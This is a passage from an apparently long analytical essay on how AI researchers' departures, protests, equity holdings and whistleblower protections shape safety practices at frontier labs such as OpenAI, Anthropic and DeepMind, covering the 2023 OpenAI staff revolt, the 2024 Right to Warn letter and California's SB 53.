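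John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024 to work on alignment. But he said he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research, so there was no breach for the company to correct. He left Anthropic after five months (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end*) and joined Murati's start-up (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*). In January 2026 some of Murati's researchers left for OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). When people move this often and for so many reasons, an employer can easily treat a departure over safety as ordinary turnover, unless the person leaving says otherwise.

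### Why leaving is easier in California than in Britain

Leike and Schulman could join a competitor at once because California does not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival after they leave. With a few exceptions, *CA Bus & Prof Code § 16600* (Justia, 2024) voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". A 2023 addition, *California § 16600.5* (Counsel Stack, 2023), makes such contracts unenforceable regardless of where and when people signed them.

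British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no broader than reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain could not join a competitor for up to a year after they stopped work, though Google kept paying them. A year is long enough in this field that a researcher may return to find the methods have changed.

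A paid non-compete weakens a DeepMind researcher's threat to leave because it makes leaving less attractive to the researcher, and managers know this. The departure would still hurt DeepMind at least as much, since it would lose the researcher's work and also pay a salary while the clause applied. Researchers remain free to join a university, a charity or a government, so the clause most restricts those who would take what they know to another lab.

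British technology companies have started to complain about non-compete clauses. Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, reported on a letter from 22 founders and executives, who called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem" because no company wants to drop its restrictions while competitors keep theirs. The prime minister promised legislation on 9 October 2026 but gave no details, according to Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*. The October Budget added little, as Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* noted.

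The effect on DeepMind will depend on the design of the non-compete reform. A working paper from the Department for Business and Trade asked for views on several options, including a limit on how long non-competes can last. The Competition and Markets Authority favoured a ban below a certain salary and a time limit above it. AI researchers would almost certainly earn more than the threshold, so under that plan DeepMind could still stop them from joining competitors, but for less time. The founders also warned that companies might switch to long notice periods and garden leave, in which departing staff stay on the payroll but do no work.

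### Who gains researchers and who loses them

Two firms that track careers have compiled the best recent figures. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated how many of each lab's hires were still there at the end of their second year, and put Anthropic slightly ahead of DeepMind and well ahead of OpenAI. Zeki Data, a British company, estimated how many people each lab hired for every one who left, using public information from August 2026 on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported these estimates in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

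| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A year earlier, SignalFire had similarly found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one, according to Fortune (2025).

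These ratios somewhat overstate how well Anthropic retains staff, because a fast-growing lab hires many people for each one it loses, however content its staff are. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply that for every 100 people at the start of the year, about 7 left Anthropic and 21 left OpenAI. Anthropic's lead is still large, but it is a factor of three rather than four. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for firm conclusions about retention.

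The figures also don't show why people moved. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the recent departures had several causes, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. They did not mention the Pentagon contract. Alex Turner had hoped that Jeff Dean would threaten to resign over that contract. Dean did leave Google in August 2026, but to launch a start-up with three colleagues. Anthropic's reputation for caution probably helps it recruit, but nobody has measured how much it helps compared with rapid growth and valuable shares.

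### How safety frameworks spread

A better test of whether practices travel with people is to follow one from lab to lab. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the safeguards for a model to the dangerous capabilities it showed in tests. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic would test for this whenever the effective computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold, and it promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

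OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. It graded each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024, with "critical capability levels" instead of safety levels. The designs are plainly related, since each lab named dangerous capabilities in advance, promised to test for them as models grew, and linked the results to stronger protection.

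But no one who moved from Anthropic seems to have carried the idea. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's preparedness team when it wrote the framework, had come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI did hire Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported, but only in February 2026. Conversely, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, recruited its founding team in 2023 largely from DeepMind, OpenAI and other established labs, yet did not publish even a draft framework until February 2025.

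The idea more likely spread through work that people from several labs did together. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and 20 co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper on testing models for extreme risks. Another co-author was Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the group that became METR, an outside organisation that tests labs' models. The group tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, advised Anthropic on its policy, and argued publicly that other labs should adopt similar ones. Christiano's departure from OpenAI therefore mattered, but he was useful because he worked for none of the competing labs, whereas a researcher who joins a rival can advise only that rival.

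Government influence is the main alternative explanation, and it fits the dates better than hiring does. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would scale up capabilities responsibly. OpenAI replied by describing the framework it was preparing. DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab that is very unlikely to have learned the practice from former Anthropic staff.

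Imitation and public pressure must have contributed too, since a lab without a policy looked careless once Anthropic had one. Public pressure explains why companies wanted something to publish, but not why they chose capability thresholds over, for example, a fixed waiting period before each release. Most likely, the research community designed the policies and governments set the deadline. Haas described a process much like this, including experts taking government posts. Christiano went on to join the American government's AI safety institute, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, joined the British one.

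The labs have since revised their frameworks and weakened their most demanding promises the most. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. DeepMind noted in its February 2025 version that some safeguards would do much less good unless other labs adopted them too, though in September it added harmful manipulation, which is close to the area OpenAI had dropped, to the risks it tracked. Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did and separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on risk.

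Testing, thresholds and published reports have therefore lasted, but the promise to stop unilaterally has not, even at Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. If moving like-minded researchers into one company were enough to sustain a burdensome norm, the promise should have lasted there. Anthropic's executives said that stopping would achieve little if others carried on, which is the reason the two-lab game would predict.

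### Old colleagues and trade secrets

It is harder to establish whether former colleagues keep rival labs in touch, because most of their conversations are private. In the best public example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Former colleagues were on both sides, which may have helped, but both companies had to agree to the exchange, and either could have refused to repeat it. A shared past can also make relations worse. To Vima describes the grievances from 2020 as wounds that never healed, and in early 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in its chatbot.

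Labs are also publishing less. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun delaying some generative-AI papers by six months and had made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. As researchers learn less from papers, they depend more on conversation and hiring, both of which can lead to a lawsuit.

In California, people may join a competitor but may not take trade secrets with them. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The best-known case in the industry began in 2017, when Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber over files that a departing engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded. Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

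xAI brought the dispute to the frontier labs. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI itself, alleging that the company was poaching staff to obtain its secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026, because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI as distinct from its recruits, but allowed xAI to amend it. California's courts also refuse to block a move merely because the employee would find it hard not to use what they know.

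The law therefore leaves people fairly free to move but makes them careful about what they say afterwards. A prudent recruit will not discuss a former employer's unpublished work, including safety work, since an unpublished test or its result can also be a trade secret. The frameworks spread so easily partly because the labs had published them, so anyone could copy them without legal risk.

### The case against leaving

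Critics within the safety community argue that departures like Amodei's have done more harm than good. They see Anthropic as another competitor in a race that its founders considered dangerous, distinguished by little except its leaders' judgement. Its restraint in 2022 may even have backfired. The Atlantic reported a year later that OpenAI's executives had hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot.

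Each new lab also makes it less likely that every lab will keep a norm. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of keeping a safeguard, two labs will both keep it 81% of the time, but three labs will all keep it only 73% of the time. Researchers who leave existing labs keep founding new ones. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which Nolan reports is worth $5.1 billion. These founders bring their knowledge of how to train powerful models, whether or not they also care about caution.

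Anthropic's defenders can answer that Google and Meta would have raced anyway, and that without a safety-minded lab at the frontier, people like Leike would have had to give up frontier research to leave OpenAI. That would have made their threats to leave less credible. Both sides rely on counterfactuals, but the evidence that Anthropic intensified competition is more direct than the evidence that it restrained anyone else. Its rivals adopted its framework without the firm promise to pause, and Anthropic has since withdrawn that promise itself.

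Departures also change the lab that researchers leave. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its most effective critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, estimated in August 2024 that its staff working on the safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. When Leike explained his resignation, he told OpenAI's remaining employees "I am counting on you" to change its culture, though his departure left them with one fewer senior colleague to help.

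In the two-lab game, suppose that each objector adds 0.1 to the penalty for skipping a safeguard, and that each lab employs 20 of them. Both labs face a penalty of 2, more than the 1 they would gain by skipping, so both keep the safeguard. If 11 objectors then move from one lab to the other, the penalty falls to 0.9 at the lab they left and rises to 3.1 at the lab they joined. The first lab now skips the safeguard, while the higher penalty doesn't change the second lab's behavior because it was already keeping the safeguard.

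Staying can also be a mistake, because a lab can use respected safety researchers to reassure recruits and regulators while ignoring their advice. Researchers in that position no longer impose any penalty on the lab, and the cause loses little if they leave. Until then, they can see what the lab is doing, influence colleagues and report wrongdoing, none of which is easy from outside. Anthropic faces the same risk, as it too loses people, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned in autumn 2026. Objectors can keep much of their access and influence by threatening to leave together, because they are all still inside the company when management decides how to respond.

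## The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023, and what growing pay does to such revolts

OpenAI's staff made a joint threat of this kind in November 2023 and got most of what they wanted within two days. No other protest at a frontier lab has involved as large a share of the workforce. But the staff wanted the dismissed chief executive back, and they defeated the directors whose job was to restrain the company.

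### Five days in November

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the company's mission of making AI benefit humanity rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. Executives and investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and he promised to investigate the dismissal. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

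On Monday, staff signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and OpenAI reinstated him and Greg Brockman. They also wanted Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as independent directors, according to Mobile World Live. Early counts showed more than 500 signatures, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That was 97% of the workforce, compared with nearly 5% at Google during the Maven dispute.

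The directors held out through Monday. Late on Tuesday they agreed in principle that Altman would return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed. Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. The staff had reversed Altman's firing, though they had not removed every director.

### Why the threat worked

OpenAI's staff could threaten to resign without having to look for other jobs. "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees," the signatories wrote, as quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. In *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, Jones (2023) described how the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce were both courting OpenAI's staff.

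Microsoft's offer also took away the board's best reason to resist. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". A board with a duty to humanity could defend that position if OpenAI's collapse would slow dangerous work. But Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the same people could have continued the same research at a company the board did not control. Google's staff had less leverage over Maven because others could do the work, whereas OpenAI's staff were offering to do the work elsewhere themselves. The board would therefore have lost its authority over the research whether or not it gave in.

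The threat could work even if some signatories were bluffing. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many employees had not wanted to work at Microsoft. But if only a third of the signatories had meant it, OpenAI would still have lost about 250 people, and the directors could not have known which ones.

Employees also had a financial stake in the outcome. OpenAI had been preparing to let staff sell shares to investors led by the firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and a mass departure would have left the shares worth little. The sale went ahead in early 2024. Investors wanted Altman back for similar reasons, and Microsoft had indicated that it would not object to his return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten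 to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The board therefore faced opposition from its staff, investors and main partner, whereas Google's management had the support of its shareholders during the 2018 staff protests.

### Why nearly everyone signed

Money cannot fully explain the revolt. Altman was popular, and many employees owed their jobs to him. They also had good reason to distrust the board, which had dismissed the head of a successful company without telling them why. The signatories complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations.

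Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence in it had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati and Sutskever both signed the staff letter, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Most of the other signatories knew nothing of the memo, so they judged the dismissal without the information that had led to it.

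The role of peer pressure is harder to assess. Business Insider also reported that some employees had felt pressured to sign, and Toner said in 2024 that staff had feared retaliation if Altman returned and they had not supported him. Pressure could explain why signatures rose from about 500 to 747 in a day, but a simpler explanation is that people signed as they woke up and read the letter. It seems clear that once most colleagues had signed, signing carried almost no risk but refusing did, because the board could not dismiss 700 people, while Altman, if he returned, could easily identify the 23 who had not signed.

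The fact that 97% of staff signed is therefore poor evidence for any single motive. Loyalty, money, caution and distrust of the board were all reasons to sign, and any one of them would have been enough. But for researchers who want to delay a release, loyalty to the company, the value of their shares and fear of their managers are all reasons not to join a protest.

The role of safety in the dispute is also unclear. Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. But Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board could not rely on him for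 the information it needed to supervise the company.

Whatever the directors' reasons, the episode greatly weakened OpenAI's main internal check. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, used it, and had to back down within five days. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Some signatories may have believed that keeping OpenAI together was the safer course, and given Microsoft's offer they may have been right. But they penalized the people who were supposed to enforce the safeguards, whereas researchers in the two-lab game penalize a company for skipping one. Staff who can act together are powerful, but they can use that power to weaken safeguards as well as to enforce them.

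### Pay and share sales since 2023

OpenAI's employees had a large financial stake in 2023, and it has grown much larger since. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta, which was assembling a new AI lab, had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. That is about $62.5 million a year, or 125 times the $500,000 at the top of Belfield's 2020 range.

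OpenAI responded in August 2025 with special bonuses for about 1,000 employees, paid out over two years. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees. Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues whom Meta had not approached.

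Employees have also turned more of their shares into cash. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's most recent employee share sale, also lists the earlier ones. OpenAI bought the shares itself in the latest sale, whereas outside investors bought them in the earlier sales. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) took the figure for Anthropic from the company's prospectus. That figure is a maximum, since nobody outside the company knows how many shares staff sold.

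| Date | Company | Shares that staff sold or could sell | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7 billion | $852 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | up to 315 million shares (about $26 billion at the offer price) | over $1 trillion |

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing the same month but has set no date, according to 李's *IPO前再套现* ("Cashing out again before the IPO").

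EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied the offer price by the 2.8 billion shares underlying staff options and restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date). The total averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, but a typical employee has less. A few hundred early employees hold much of the total, and the figure ignores tax and the cost of exercising the options, though that cost averages only $2.91 a share. Cameron relays an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. If that is right, the median is probably nearer $10 million than $44 million.

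### What shares do to a threat to leave

High pay helps objectors because it shows how scarce they are. A company that pays a researcher $60 million a year presumably expects to lose more than that if the researcher leaves. A researcher with such an offer from a rival can also risk angering their current employer.

But much of the pay consists of shares that vest, meaning that they become the employee's property in instalments, typically over four years. An employee who resigns or is dismissed forfeits whatever has not vested. Suppose two researchers each hold $8 million, and each thinks that criticising the company in public carries a 25% chance of dismissal. The first holds the whole sum in unvested shares. Speaking out has an expected cost of 0.25 × $8 million, or $2 million. The second researcher's shares vested long ago and the researcher has sold them, so dismissal would take none of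 the $8 million and the expected cost is nothing. (Both would lose their salaries, but each could probably find another well-paid job.)

The first researcher also has a reason to wait. If the shares vest evenly over four years, only $4 million is at risk after two years, and the expected cost falls to $1 million. But by then the company will have released the model that worried the researcher. Acting with colleagues lowers the expected cost much faster. If enough people sign to cut the chance of dismissal to 1%, the expected cost is $80,000, even with all $8 million unvested.

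Vesting differs from a lock-up, which stops shareholders from selling for a time after a listing but lets them keep their shares if they leave. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. An employee whose shares have vested can therefore resign and keep them, but their value will depend on Anthropic's share price until the lock-up ends. An employer may still put vested shares at risk, as Daniel Kokotajlo found when he left OpenAI in 2024.

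A falling share price affects colleagues too. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.30 on their second, which took about $25 billion off the staff's holdings, or $4.7 million per employee on average. No whistleblower caused that fall, but a researcher whose warning lowered the price half as much would cost each colleague more than $2 million on average, and could expect some of them to be angry. Because a warning can lower the share price, a critic also has more influence over management, which now answers to shareholders.

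Equity helped the revolt of 2023 but would hinder most protests about safety. OpenAI's staff would have lost much of their wealth if the revolt had failed. In a safety protest, they could lose money by succeeding. If researchers who each held $8 million in vested shares won a delay that reduced their company's value by 10%, each would lose $800,000, even if nobody was dismissed.

Competition for researchers has loosened these ties somewhat. In December 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI stopped making new employees wait six months before their first shares vested, having already cut the wait from a year. Rivals often compensate recruits for the shares they give up, so moving to another lab may cost them little. Charities, universities and governments can seldom do this. An objector with a lot of unvested stock can therefore more easily afford to join a competitor than to join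 an organisation that would scrutinise the labs, although joining such an organisation might do more for safety.

Share sales should have the opposite effect, since they give employees enough money to afford to leave. So far, though, many have kept their shares. Anthropic's staff sold less stock early in 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the listing, according to 金融界. Pledging to give shares away doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest either. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Someone who plans to donate most of their wealth gains less personally from a high share price, but may still feel a duty to protect it.

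It is too early to tell whether the listing will lead to more departures or more candour. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. Wealth may have contributed, but Anthropic had also withdrawn its promise to pause, which would have been enough to alienate some of its old allies.

### Who takes work that others think wrong

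Researchers can also raise a company's costs without any organised protest, if enough of them demand higher pay for work they think wrong. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tested whether people do this. In its model, a worker accepts a job if *w* − *c* − *θm* is at least as large as *u*, where *w* is the wage, *c* the cost of effort, *θ* how much the worker minds doing immoral work, *m* how immoral people consider the job, and *u* what the worker could get elsewhere. If *m* rises, people with a high *θ* drop out, employers have to pay more to fill the posts, and people with a low *θ* take them.

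Swiss wage data fit the prediction. Schneider and colleagues asked people to rate the morality of various industries and compared the ratings with wages, adjusting for differences between workers and jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived immorality went with wages 7% to 15% higher, depending on the industries and the raters. A 9% premium on OpenAI's stock awards, which came to about $6 billion in 2025, would cost the company about $540 million a year. This is only a rough illustration, because tobacco and weapons companies may pay well for other reasons.

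Laboratory experiments can rule out such reasons. In the first, 240 participants competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client who had to choose among ten options. In some markets the job was to recommend a harmless option, and in others it was to dishonestly recommend the one option that would cost the client money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. Wages for the harmless job settled at about 2.90 Swiss francs, and the dishonest job paid 2.58 francs more on average. Schneider and colleagues had first used a dice game to identify participants who would lie for personal gain. Those participants applied for the dishonest job in 91% of rounds, compared with 62% for everyone else. When the job was harmless, both groups nearly always applied.

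The second experiment, with 354 participants, more closely resembles the situation of a researcher who expects a colleague to take over any work they refuse. The job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Computer-controlled workers filled any vacancies, so refusing the job prevented nothing, while anyone who took it could pay a little to reduce the harm. Someone who cared only about results should therefore have taken the job and reduced the harm, but the more scrupulous participants still applied in only 79% of rounds, compared with 97% for the less scrupulous. The job again paid more than harmless work.

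These results suggest that some researchers will avoid work they think is wrong even when their refusal changes nothing, and that a company with a bad reputation will have to pay more. They give no evidence that a good reputation lowers pay, since jobs that helped the gun-safety charity paid no less than neutral ones. Most participants were students playing for a few francs, and many researchers at frontier labs think their work is good for the world, so the size of the effect may be very different there.

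The selection reduces safety if it leaves a lab with people who care less about harm. Across the jobs that helped or hurt the charity, the scrupulous participants paid to improve the outcome 40% of the time and the others 16%. Surprisingly, participants in the harmful job paid 17 percentage points more often than those in the beneficial job. Adjusting for their higher wages reduced the gap to 10 points, so some of them may have paid because they felt able to afford it. But they already had the money, and none held unvested shares that they would lose by offending their employer.

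## The Right to Warn letter of 2024 and the whistleblower laws that followed

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take away the vested shares of people who left, as well as their unvested ones. After journalists exposed this, a group of current and former staff asked the leading labs for a right to warn the public. Some labs changed their policies, and legislators began to write AI whistleblower laws, which would forbid retaliation against people who report certain wrongs or dangers through certain channels.

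### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to a Vox article by Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. The secrecy made the agreement more effective, because people who had signed could not tell their old colleagues what to expect.

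Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in spring 2024 after losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

When Vox published the terms in May, Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. This became harder to believe when Vox obtained the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled employees' equity. Altman had signed them, and according to Business Insider they contained sweeping powers over that equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that other senior executives had signed such documents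 too. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from existing clauses.

OpenAI had good reason to retreat quickly. A recruit who learns that the company can take back vested shares will value those shares less. The story also broke the same month Leike and Sutskever left. OpenAI gave up little by conceding, since by its own account it had never used the power. Nearly everyone also shared the norm, including people with no opinion about AI risk.

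The dispute moved to regulators in July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* relayed a Washington Post report that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalize staff for speaking to federal regulators and required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop such disclosures. In August the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the agreements, and the following year introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

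### The letter and its four demands

Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Of its 13 signatories, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had joined the KAIST boycott in 2018, endorsed the letter.

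The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
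2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories limited the fourth demand by accepting that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, also distinguished trade secrets from other confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret would help another organisation copy a system, whereas a competitor could not build anything with a confidential record of an internal argument about safety.

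Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, but without it readers could not judge whether any lab had broken a safety norm. The letter's procedural demands were easier to support, however, since people did not have to accept a particular view about extinction to think that staff should be able to speak.

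Ordinary whistleblower law gave the signatories little help because it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. In 2024 no American law stopped a company from releasing a model that its own researchers considered dangerous, or from breaking a voluntary promise such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team. A federal statute protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Private-sector workers rely on separate laws that each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

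### What the labs have conceded

The labs have made the most progress on non-disparagement terms. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports that Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. OpenAI released former staff from their terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. At DeepMind, the lifelong clause that Sofia Liguori published in October 2026 shows that the letter's first demand was still unmet more than two years later.

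Progress on anonymous reporting is harder to judge. OpenAI opened a hotline for anonymous reports in April 2024, before the letter, and published its whistleblowing policy that October. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), has a separate category for AI safety. But according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, reports went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI if a complaint led to a lawsuit. The signatories had wanted a route to the board and to an independent body, partly to avoid this conflict of interest.

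Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff could report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, the executive in charge of that policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how well the system worked. But the published policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its firm promise to pause, so staff could no longer report the most important breach the whistleblowing policy had covered.

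Google, xAI, Meta and the French lab Mistral had not published full policies by then. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the advocacy group's assessment of the labs, noted that Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but that DeepMind had no public policy of its own. xAI told the institute only that it had a private policy for its employees, so potential recruits and outside researchers cannot check whether it is a good one.

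The third and fourth demands, which concern speaking to the public, have made the least progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it less risky for former staff to criticise them, but current staff can still lose their jobs for doing so. American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no right an employee can enforce in court. Staff need legislation for protection that does not depend on their employer's goodwill.

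### What California's SB 53 protects

A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models, began by quoting the Right to Warn letter. In Haas's terms, the researchers were now advising a government, though they could not compel their own employers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but a year later he signed a less demanding bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

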